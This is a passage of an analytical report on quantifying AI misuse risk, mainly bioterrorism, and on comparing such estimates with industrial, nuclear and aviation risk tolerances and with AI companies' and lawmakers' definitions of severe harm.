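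The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Their typical answers were close to Righetti's, though individuals disagreed so much that some of their ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. They had read Righetti's draft first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In a separate survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen these estimates, gave about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% with AI. Righetti suggests the survey's baseline is higher partly because it also counted laboratory accidents.

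### Why the central values don't multiply

A 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. With AI, the annual chance is 1.05%, which gives about 26,000 expected deaths rather than the reported 14,000.

The likely reason is that the tables mix medians and means. The median is the middle value across the simulations. The mean is the total divided by the number of simulations, so a few enormous values can pull it far above the median. If Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic follows a lognormal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. The figure of 2.5 million therefore looks like a mean.

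One of Righetti's charts shows that the figure of 2,000 deaths is a median, and the 0.15% probably is too. Multiplying 0.15% by the median severity of 1 million deaths gives 1,500 deaths, which is closer to the reported 2,000 but still doesn't match it.

This matters because an expected value is a mean. If the simulated death figures are also roughly lognormal, the width of their intervals implies means about four times as high as the medians. Expected deaths would then be around 8,000 a year in the baseline and 58,000 with AI, so AI would add about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000. These calculations are rough, but an error of this size could easily change a decision.

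The mean is also harder to estimate, because it depends on the rarest outcomes. Most of the sources Righetti compares put the average epidemic at 1–4.5 million deaths. When Righetti leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4–1.1 million.

Righetti's instructions to the reviewers include a simpler example, in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The instructions give the mean as 1.4 million deaths, but the correct figure is about 1.05 million. The worst outcome accounts for 96% of that, so a forecaster who considered only the two more likely outcomes would miss nearly all of the expected deaths.

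Subtracting medians can also mislead. Among the six experts alone, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each of these medians may come from a different person, so the difference of 2,000 deaths might not match any expert's estimate. It is safer to calculate the added deaths separately for each expert, or within each simulation, and then average the results.

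### What expected deaths hide

Losing 1,000 people every year and facing a 1% yearly chance of losing 100,000 give the same expected number of deaths. Over a decade, however, the steady loss kills 10,000 people, while the 1% chance has about a 90% probability of killing nobody and otherwise kills at least 100,000.

The two risks also call for different kinds of evidence. If 1,000 people died every year, a developer could improve its safeguards and see whether the number fell. Rare attacks provide almost no such feedback. By the three-over-*n* rule, a developer would need about 224 years without an attack to show from the record alone that the invented rate is no higher than 1.34% a year.

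Righetti's interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths is easy to misread for a similar reason. It describes uncertainty about the long-run yearly average, not the range of deaths in a typical year. By Righetti's central estimate, 99.85% of years would have no such epidemic, and any epidemic that did happen would kill more than 10,000 people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks and also gives a range of uncertainty about expected yearly harm.

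Those models also treat damage per attack as likely to have a fat tail, which means that rare catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm. Suppose that in the invented example, 90% of successful attacks killed 10,000 people and 10% killed 910,000. The average would still be 100,000 deaths per attack:

| | Every attack kills 100,000 | 90% kill 10,000 and 10% kill 910,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an extra attack that kills at least 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
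| Yearly chance of one that kills at least 100,000 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Yearly chance of one that kills at least 500,000 | 0% | 0.11% |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 1,140 | 1,140 |

In the right-hand column, 91% of the expected deaths come from an event with a yearly chance of about 1 in 880. An analyst who assumed every attack would cause the typical 10,000 deaths would report 114 extra deaths a year instead of 1,140. A few rows like these are a simple version of the curve Kaplan and Garrick recommend, and they show which kind of risk the average comes from.

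### Estimating the parts or asking for the total

Righetti builds the yearly figure from separate parameters. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also ask experts about one parameter at a time. The alternative is to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much harm it will cause in a year. Researchers disagree about which method gives better estimates.

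People who prefer separate parameters argue that narrow questions are easier to think about. Two experts who give different yearly totals may be imagining different attackers or targets, and a detailed scenario gets them to answer the same question. Some older research on expert judgement also supports breaking questions up, although it didn't concern AI. Separate parameters also show where the risk comes from. A reader of Righetti's estimate can see how much depends on the number of people who try and can substitute another value, which isn't possible with an expert's single total.

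Critics reply that a product of parameters can leave out the most important effects. If cyberattacks became much more profitable, more criminals would launch them, but victims would also spend more on defence and governments might step in. An expert who estimates the yearly total directly can account for these responses, at least roughly. If experts agree on every parameter but disagree about the total, they probably disagree with how the modeller combined the parameters, and that disagreement would not show up in the calculation.

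A related weakness is ignoring dependence between the parameters. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to do this, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all attackers would pass each one. If the stages are independent, about 3% of attackers pass all five. If the same half passes every stage, 50% do.

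Righetti warned the reviewers that long chains of estimates tend to come out too low because the steps are not independent. For example, the few STEM graduates who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually skilled and determined, so they should also have a better chance of avoiding the police. Several reviewers found it hard to use success in practice as a separate parameter. Another worried that the process would compound errors, and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

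Estimating each parameter separately also takes a lot of expert time. The project behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its scenarios, and had language models imitate a panel of experts for the others.

Analysts can use both methods. Righetti's reviewers first estimated the parameters, then saw the total these implied, and then gave their own total. Several changed the number, but as a group they stayed close to it. This is only mild support for the model, since they had just seen its total. The separate survey is a better check because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates, and its figures were about twice as high. Either a long chain of estimates that came out too low or the laboratory accidents could explain that gap.

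## The units in which risk tolerances are set

To judge whether a risk estimated at 1.1% a year is acceptable, a reader needs a tolerance that specifies the same things as the estimate: an event, its severity, an exposure, a period, a baseline and the people at risk. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry also set a numerical limit on how likely the event can be. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly defined how severe a harm must be to count, without saying what likelihood is acceptable.

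### Aviation's limit per flight-hour

Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US aviation regulator, under which the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

This limit specifies the event and the unit of exposure. It doesn't count deaths, so it is the same for a nearly empty aircraft as for a full one. It also doesn't set a yearly number of failures, which depends on how much people fly. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at the limit would have such a failure about once a century, and one that flew ten times as much would have one about every ten years. The limit doesn't cap any one person's risk either. If the failure is always fatal, a pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year has a yearly risk of 1 in a million, while a passenger who flies 10 hours has a risk of 1 in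 100 million.

A limit also has to specify which failures it covers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three then replaced them. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone who missed the change in scope would think the limit had more than tripled. Similarly, separate limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks would each have to be stricter than one limit for both to keep the total risk the same.

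### Nuclear and industrial limits per year

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper boundary of the tolerable range at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower boundary at 1 in a million. For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. Within the tolerable range, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

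The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the risk that a person on or off a nuclear site dies from radiation after an accident. They appear in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of ONR's guidance for inspectors. Koessler and colleagues quote the same figures from the 2020 revision of the previous edition, but describe them as limits per plant-year. That unit is slightly different, because a person who lives near two plants could face twice the risk if each plant had its own allowance.

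Yearly limits need rules for how to count risk over the year. HSE applies its limits to a hypothetical person with a fixed amount of exposure. Otherwise, an employer could keep replacing its workers and claim that each one had only a short exposure. ONR warns inspectors about operators who justify a dangerous period solely by averaging it over a longer one. An AI developer whose classifiers failed for a week might be tempted to average that week's risk over the whole year.

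Both regulators have a separate limit for accidents that kill many people:

- HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit covers one major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that a company runs on one site.
- ONR's figures are for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The risk from a whole site is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, and below 1 in 10 million a year inspectors should not press for improvements. ONR includes people who die years later from the radiation.

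HSE based its limit on a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI misuse is even less like a chemical plant than those are, since it has no site and the people who do the harm intend it.

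| Limit | Event and severity | Unacceptable above | Exposure and period | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing; no number of deaths | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour | Not specified |
| HSE, individual | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year | Individual |
| ONR, individual | Death from radiation after an accident | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year | Individual |
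| HSE, societal | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Per industrial activity per year | Societal |
| ONR, societal | Accident that kills 100 or more, at once or later | 1 in 100,000 | Per site per year | Societal |

The table has no column for the baseline because none of these limits specifies one. They hardly need one, since there would be no accidents without the plant. A limit on misuse risk does need a baseline, because some attackers would try, and a few might succeed, without any AI model.

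### The curve of frequency against deaths

HSE used an FN curve to develop its limit for 50 deaths. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. The curve cannot rise from left to right, because every event that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100.

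The last section included a version of the invented example in which 90% of successful attacks kill 10,000 people and 10% kill 910,000. The FN curve for the risk that the model adds is flat at about 1.1% a year up to 10,000 deaths. It then drops to 0.11%, stays there up to 910,000 deaths and falls to zero. On ordinary axes, the area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year:

*10,000 × 0.0114 + 900,000 × 0.00114 ≈ 1,140*

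If every attack killed 100,000 people, the curve would have the same area under it but a different shape. A regulator can therefore use an FN curve to treat the two cases differently, which a limit on expected deaths would not allow. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a risk is within the limit only if its whole curve stays below the line.

HSE's limit for 50 deaths is a single point on such a chart, and so is each of ONR's two figures for 100 deaths. To extend a point into a line, someone has to choose how steeply the line falls. One option is to let an accident with ten times the deaths be a tenth as frequent. A regulator who particularly wants to avoid disasters might allow it only a hundredth of the frequency. Extended from HSE's point, these two lines give very different limits:

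| Deaths in one event | A tenth as often for ten times the deaths | A hundredth as often for ten times the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 billion a year |

At 100,000 deaths, the limits differ by a factor of 2,000. If someone applies HSE's figure to a mass-casualty attack, the resulting limit therefore depends mostly on the slope they chose, and much less on HSE's decision about Canvey Island.

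Existing limits for large accidents also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The UK limit for transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable frequency at 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion. Some of this gap may exist because one figure covers far more activity than the other. Limits on individual risk vary much less. Many regulators use 1 in a million a year, possibly because they copied each other.

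### Why regulators keep individual and societal limits apart

An individual limit protects each person from carrying too much of the risk, however much everyone else benefits, but it doesn't limit how many people can die at once. Suppose a nuclear site had a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident that killed all 100,000 people in a nearby town. Each resident's risk would be a fifth of ONR's upper individual limit, but the chance of an accident that killed 100 or more people would be twice ONR's societal limit.

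A plant can also fail the individual limit but pass the societal one. If a remote plant exposed its only neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, that risk would be ten times the individual limit. The plant would still pass any societal limit, because no accident there could kill many people.

For harms that could affect anyone in the world, a limit on individual risk allows many deaths. If all 8 billion people faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, HSE would class each person's risk as broadly acceptable, although about 8,000 people would die every year. A tolerance for large-scale misuse therefore needs a societal limit.

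An average can also hide a higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

Regulators may also enforce the two kinds of limit differently. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. HSE expects operators to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. Societal risk can still affect how much an operator has to spend. According to legal guidance in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, judgements about whether a cost is grossly disproportionate should reflect the possibility of "large numbers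 of people being killed in one go".

### What AI companies and laws have defined

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't include a probability or a time period, and it doesn't require the harm to come from one event. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but was still using the existing version on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

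The framework says that safeguards on highly capable models should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, calls this "super vague" and objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. That seems fair, because a developer could accept a 1% yearly chance of thousands of deaths, or reject even a 1 in a million chance, and be consistent with the wording either way.

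California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much lower severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" requires some likelihood, but the definition includes no probability or time period.

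"Materially contribute" also does not specify a baseline. Koessler and colleagues describe a stricter legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. If an attacker got useful help from a model but would have succeeded anyway, the model might have contributed materially to the deaths without increasing the number of successful attacks.

OpenAI now uses both levels of severity. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the law, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The other level, "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars, is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for damage. An attack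 that killed 500 people would be well above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Anyone who claims that a model is unlikely to cause severe harm therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code has risk acceptance criteria but leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer. Developers define measurable tiers for each major risk based on what a model can do, and they may add estimates of the risk itself. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. Two developers could follow this procedure and accept very different chances of the same harm.

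Anthropic rates its risks in words. In February 2026, it called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Unlike the definitions above, this describes the size of the risk, but a reader can't convert it into a yearly probability or a number of deaths. HSE uses "very low" for a 1 in a million yearly chance that a particular person dies. Someone might also use it for Righetti's baseline estimate of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic that would kill more than 10,000 people, which is 0.15%, or 1,500 times higher. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely set their limits in words alone.

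| Definition or rating | Severity | Likelihood | Period | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | None | None |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | None | None |
| EU Code, acceptance criteria | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
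| Anthropic's rating | No number of deaths | "Very low but not negligible" | None | Other developers' systems, for marginal risk |

On an FN chart, the definitions from OpenAI and SB 53 would each mark a number of deaths on the horizontal axis but no frequency on the vertical axis. They are useful for deciding which risks a developer must assess and report, but they can't show that a risk is small enough to accept. SB 53's definition, for example, sets no limit on the acceptable chance of 51 deaths.

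Future laws may have the same gap. In its proposed Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests a definition in line with SB 53 but shortens the description of severity to "significant death, injury, or damage". One option in the proposal would let a government agency seek fines or restrictions if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. A court or an agency would have to decide what "significant" means in both phrases.

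### Whether a risk threshold should decide a release

Developers mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards, without an estimate of the chance of an attack.

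Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds but use risk thresholds to set them. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it in release decisions. The company could also compare a direct estimate of the risk with the limit, as one consideration among several.

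A limit on expected deaths would help make thresholds in different domains consistent, because the same limit would apply to each. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. The limit would also make it harder for a company to look at its estimate first and then decide that the result is acceptable.

The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. Analysts have few past incidents to learn from, so they depend on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments know more about the attackers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

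A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. But separate assessors may miss how the steps depend on each other. Righetti warned that missing this dependence makes long chains of estimates too low, so outside checks on the whole estimate seem safer.

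Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues similarly advised the US standards agency NIST that comparing an estimate with a risk threshold should not determine whether a developer deploys a model. The two papers are not independent, since Schuett and Anderljung worked on both.

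Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to let one number decide a release, but a weaker reason to have no number. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has already made some judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and others can challenge that judgement more easily if it is written down. Nuclear regulators, who have far more experience of estimating risk, don't let the numbers decide everything either. ONR's framework has no legal status, and a plant above the upper limit may keep operating for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk, and consider shutting the plant down if there isn't one.

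Choosing the number is a separate problem. Koessler and colleagues describe three methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators combined the last two by calculating aviation's benefit per death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue could badly understate the benefits, because a scientific discovery may be worth much more to society than the developer earns from it.

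A limit on marginal risk also needs a baseline, and developers use different ones. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons counts the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline has changed from the tools available in 2023 to other developers' current systems.

Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, organisations set their risk criteria during planning, before they analyse the risk. If developers also chose the baseline then, they couldn't pick whichever one gave the lowest result. They would still need to agree on a common baseline, because two companies with identical models and the same numerical limit could reach opposite decisions if one measured from a 2021 baseline and the other from its competitors' latest release.

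## Comparing an estimate with a tolerance, and the errors that mixed units cause

An estimate can be compared with a tolerance only when all six parts of the two statements match. They rarely match at first, so most of the work is converting them. The comparison is then a single division.

### The procedure

Suppose the developer of the invented model reports a 1.7% chance of an extra attack per release. Someone asks whether that would meet HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The steps are:

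1. **Write out both statements in full.** If either one leaves out the event, severity, exposure, period, baseline or people at risk, fill the gap with an assumption and label it as one.
2. **Convert the estimate to the tolerance's event, exposure and period.** The release lasts 18 months, so 1.7% becomes 1.14% a year. An attack that kills 100,000 people is also an event that kills 50 or more, so the severity needs no conversion.
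3. **Match the baseline.** HSE's limit doesn't specify one. The developer's figure covers only the attacks that the model adds. With the attacks that would happen anyway, it would be 1.34% a year.
4. **Carry the uncertainty through.** Repeat the conversion for each plausible set of assumptions, not just for the central one.
5. **Compare.** An added risk of 1.14% a year is about 57 times the limit of 0.02%.

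In step 2, converting the estimate is safer than converting the tolerance, because a tolerance records somebody's decision about a particular kind of event. Extending HSE's limit from 50 deaths to 100,000 would require choosing a slope for the line, and the invented model would then exceed the limit by a factor of at least 100,000 instead of 57, which is the smallest factor available.

Step 4 can change whether the estimated risk exceeds the limit. If an attacker needs five answers instead of one, the added risk falls to about 1 in 15,000 a year, a third of the limit. An analyst who thought the two cases equally likely should average them, which gives 0.57% a year, still 29 times the limit. To get the average below the limit, the analyst would have to be almost 99% sure that one answer isn't enough. So the comparison shows which assumption most needs evidence, even if it can't settle whether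 the model is safe enough.

Ideally, one group would estimate the risk and another would compare the estimate with the tolerance. Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances they set beforehand.

### The invented example in every unit

The table below gives the main figures for the invented model, assuming that one answer is enough and that failures are spread evenly. The third column shows whether any of the aviation, nuclear or industrial limits in the last section uses the same unit.

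| Unit | Figure | Limit in the same unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per disguised harmful query | 0.1% answered | None | n/a |
| Per attacker, for help | 63% get at least one answer | None | n/a |
| Per attacker, for harm | 0.06% added chance of an attack | None | n/a |
| Per release | 1.7% added chance of an attack | None | n/a |
| Per year | 1.1% added chance of an attack | 1 in 5,000 for 50 or more deaths | About 57 times the limit |
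| Expected deaths per year | 1,140 | None | n/a |
| Expected deaths per query from all users | 3 per billion | None | n/a |
| Per person in the world per year | 1.4 in 10 million | 1 in a million | About a seventh of the limit |

Every row describes the same model, safeguards and attackers. A developer could cite a reassuring row and a critic an alarming one without either saying anything false.

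The figure per query is especially easy to misuse because aviation's limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, is also stated per billion. The two can't be meaningfully compared, since queries and flight-hours are different units. Three deaths per billion queries looks three times worse than the aviation limit, but if we count attacks instead of deaths, the model adds about 3 per 100 trillion queries, which looks about 30,000 times better.

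### Passing one limit and failing another

The last row passes because 1,140 deaths a year, spread over 8 billion people, are a tiny risk to each person. The average person's risk would reach 1 in a million per year only if the model caused an attack with 100,000 deaths about every 12 years. HSE recognises that the average risk to each person can be low while the total across the population is unacceptable, as the public response to a railway disaster can show.

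The result also depends on who is in the average. If every attacker aimed at the same city of 10 million people, each resident's added risk would be about 1.1 in 10,000 a year. That is just above the level HSE calls unacceptable for the public, although the worldwide average would still be 1.4 in 10 million. An individual limit is meant to protect the people most at risk, so the estimate should give their risk separately if they can be identified.

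HSE's guidance on chemical hazards shows individual and societal risk in separate diagrams, and a good result in one doesn't offset a bad result in the other. The invented model meets the individual risk limit but exceeds the societal risk limit. Reporting only the individual result would omit the societal limit, which is the one designed for this kind of event.

### Whether a limit for one plant fits a global service

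HSE says its societal limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, so the factor of 57 needs some defence. HSE defines a single major industrial activity as one whose risk is assessed as a whole, and its examples include a cross-country pipeline and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An AI model that one company runs for the whole world could be treated as a single activity in the same way, which weakens the objection that a model has no site and no neighbours.

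A better objection is that a service with a billion users might warrant a larger allowance than one factory. Fifty-seven chemical sites, each exactly at HSE's limit, would together have accidents with 50 or more deaths as often as the invented model leads to extra attacks. The world has far more than 57 such sites, and people accept them for their benefits.

But this argument is based only on how often the events happen. If each accident at the 57 sites killed 50 people, the sites together would cause about 0.6 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,140 from the model. The model's benefits would have to match those of more than 100,000 sites to justify it on the same terms.

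The tolerance also depends on whether the activity has started. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. That is ten times stricter than its upper limit for the public, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making changes around existing ones. Similarly, nobody depends yet on an unreleased model, although withholding it could mean giving up large benefits.

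Limits from industry are therefore more useful as a check on the order of magnitude than as a pass mark. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". The differences between a chemical plant and an AI service could easily explain an estimate of twice the limit for the invented model, but they can't easily explain a factor of 57 when each event is also 2,000 times deadlier.

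### Reading a bypass rate as a harm rate

The invented model answers 0.1% of disguised harmful queries. Misreading this as a 0.1% chance of mass death per harmful query would imply that the 20,000 such queries a year cause 20 attacks and 2 million deaths. But it takes about 1,800 harmful answers to produce one extra attack, because most attackers fail even with help.

The same confusion can make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 0.1% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and the developer reports a failure rate of 0.1%. The numbers match, but the added chance of an attack is 11 times the limit.

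A statement with this error usually includes a percentage but no number of deaths and no time period. The correction is to carry the rate through the rest of the calculation, from queries to attackers to successful attacks, before comparing it with anything.

On paper, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates the performance of safeguards from the risk of harm. For each safeguard, the company chooses a performance measure and a target. The report on the safeguards must also assess the residual risk of severe harm. Without that assessment, a developer would know whether its safeguards had met their targets, but not whether the targets were strict enough.

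### Setting a yearly expected loss against the severity of one event

An expected loss includes the probability of an event, whereas a severity threshold describes how bad the event is if it happens. If only one side of a comparison has "expected" or "per year" in it, the two sides probably aren't directly comparable.

Righetti's otherwise careful report on bioterrorism contains an example. Righetti writes in the summary that a scenario in which future AI passes both of the report's tests, for help in the laboratory and help with planning, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and gives the threshold as $100 billion. The scenario reaches that figure through 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, each valued at $8.75 million based on US government guidance on how much to spend to prevent a death.

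Righetti misquotes OpenAI's threshold in one place but quotes it correctly in the conclusion as "hundreds of billions of dollars", so $100 billion would fall short. The definition also includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and 12,000 deaths would meet that part.

The units are a bigger problem. The $100 billion is an average over many years, and about 99% of those years would have no such epidemic. A typical epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million deaths, would cost about $22 trillion at the same value per life. Even the smallest epidemic in the estimate kills 10,000 people, so all of them would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, including those that could happen without AI.

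So Righetti's conclusion is right, but the calculation doesn't support it. If AI had added a hundredth as much risk, the same method would have given $1 billion a year and suggested that no severe harm was at stake, although the epidemics would have been just as deadly.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from one event, so one could defend the comparison by arguing that 12,000 deaths spread over a year would count. But the 12,000 is an expected value, and in most years nobody would die. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is clearer, because its thresholds for deaths and property damage apply to a single incident.

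Splitting the expected loss back into a probability and a severity corrects the comparison. Righetti estimates that an epidemic meeting OpenAI's definition has a 0.15% chance per year without AI and 1.05% with it. OpenAI doesn't specify an acceptable chance, but it associates its "High" threshold for biological capability with a significantly increased likelihood of attacks, and a sevenfold increase is good evidence of that.

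Righetti makes a better-matched comparison in the same report by plotting the scenarios on a chart adapted from the UK's National Risk Register. The chart has separate axes for likelihood and impact, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss appear at different points.

### Giving every release its own allowance

Suppose a regulator allows each release a 2% chance of leading to an extra attack. The invented model passes with 1.7%, and so does every equally risky successor. After ten years of such releases, the chance of at least one extra attack is 11%. If ten developers do the same and each attracts its own 20 attackers a year, the chance is 11% after one year and 68% after ten, even though every release complies with the rule.

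A limit "per model" or "per release" is a warning sign if nothing limits the number of models or releases. A shared risk budget starts from the total. The regulator might allow a 1% yearly chance of an extra attack from all AI models together and give ten developers 0.1% each, which each developer would divide among its own models. If a developer used its whole share on one model for 18 months, that release could add 0.15% over the period. The invented model would add about 11 times that much.

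Other industries already do something similar on a smaller scale. HSE's limit covers everything a chemical company runs on one site, so the company can't claim a separate allowance for each tank. Applied to AI, the same principle would set one limit for all of a developer's models, but it wouldn't limit the number of developers.

Dividing the budget fairly is difficult. Equal shares would give a small company with a weak model as much as a company with a billion users. Shares proportional to traffic would reward growth, and a developer could get a larger allowance by adding harmless queries, which do nothing to stop an attacker. New companies would also need a share, which would have to come from a reserve or from the existing companies' shares.

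The developers' estimates also have to sum to the total risk. In the earlier example with two equally risky models and the same attackers, only assigning risk in order of release gave the right total, 2.3%. But that method favours the second company, which is assigned 0.6% while the first is assigned 1.7%.

The Shapley value, a fairer rule from game theory, averages each company's contribution over every possible order of release. Here it would assign each company about 1.2%, and the two shares would add up to the true total. The calculation requires a joint estimate, since neither company can work out its share without knowing how effective the other's safeguards are.

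OpenAI's framework already requires it to review other developers' models with similar capabilities, and any public evidence about their safeguards, when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This gives OpenAI a picture of the baseline, but there is no agreed total to compare it with, and a company could not set one for its competitors. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, and that seems even more true of a budget that several companies have to share.

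### Setting added risk against a limit on total risk

In the two-model example, suppose the limit is a 1% chance of an attack per release period, from all sources. The second company reports that its model adds 0.6% and claims to be within the limit. The two models together add 2.3%, and attackers would have a 0.3% chance of success without either model, so the total is about 2.6%.

The opposite mistake, applying HSE's limit to the total risk, is unfair to developers because even a model that added no risk would fail. Without the invented model, the yearly chance of an attack would already be 0.2%, ten times that limit.

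Words such as "adds", "increase", "uplift" and "beyond" indicate marginal risk. If they appear in only the estimate or only the tolerance, the analyst needs to add the baseline to the marginal figure or subtract it from the absolute one.

OpenAI's framework shows why the difference matters. It allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

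These restrictions are real, but most of them concern what OpenAI would add. Suppose a competitor of the invented developer released an equally capable model that answered everything. All 30 attackers would get help from it, for an added risk of 2.7% over 18 months. The invented developer could then remove most of its safeguards without adding any risk. If the competitor later repaired its model, attackers would switch to the invented developer's, and the total would stay high until that developer restored its safeguards. With a limit on the total, it would be clear throughout that something had to change, though not which company should act first.

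### Using a median where the limit concerns the mean

Righetti's central estimate with AI is a 1.05% chance of a deliberate epidemic per year, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. If a regulator's limit were 2% per year, the central estimate would be below it. But if that estimate is a median and the simulated values are roughly lognormal, the range implies a mean of about 2.6%, which is above the limit.

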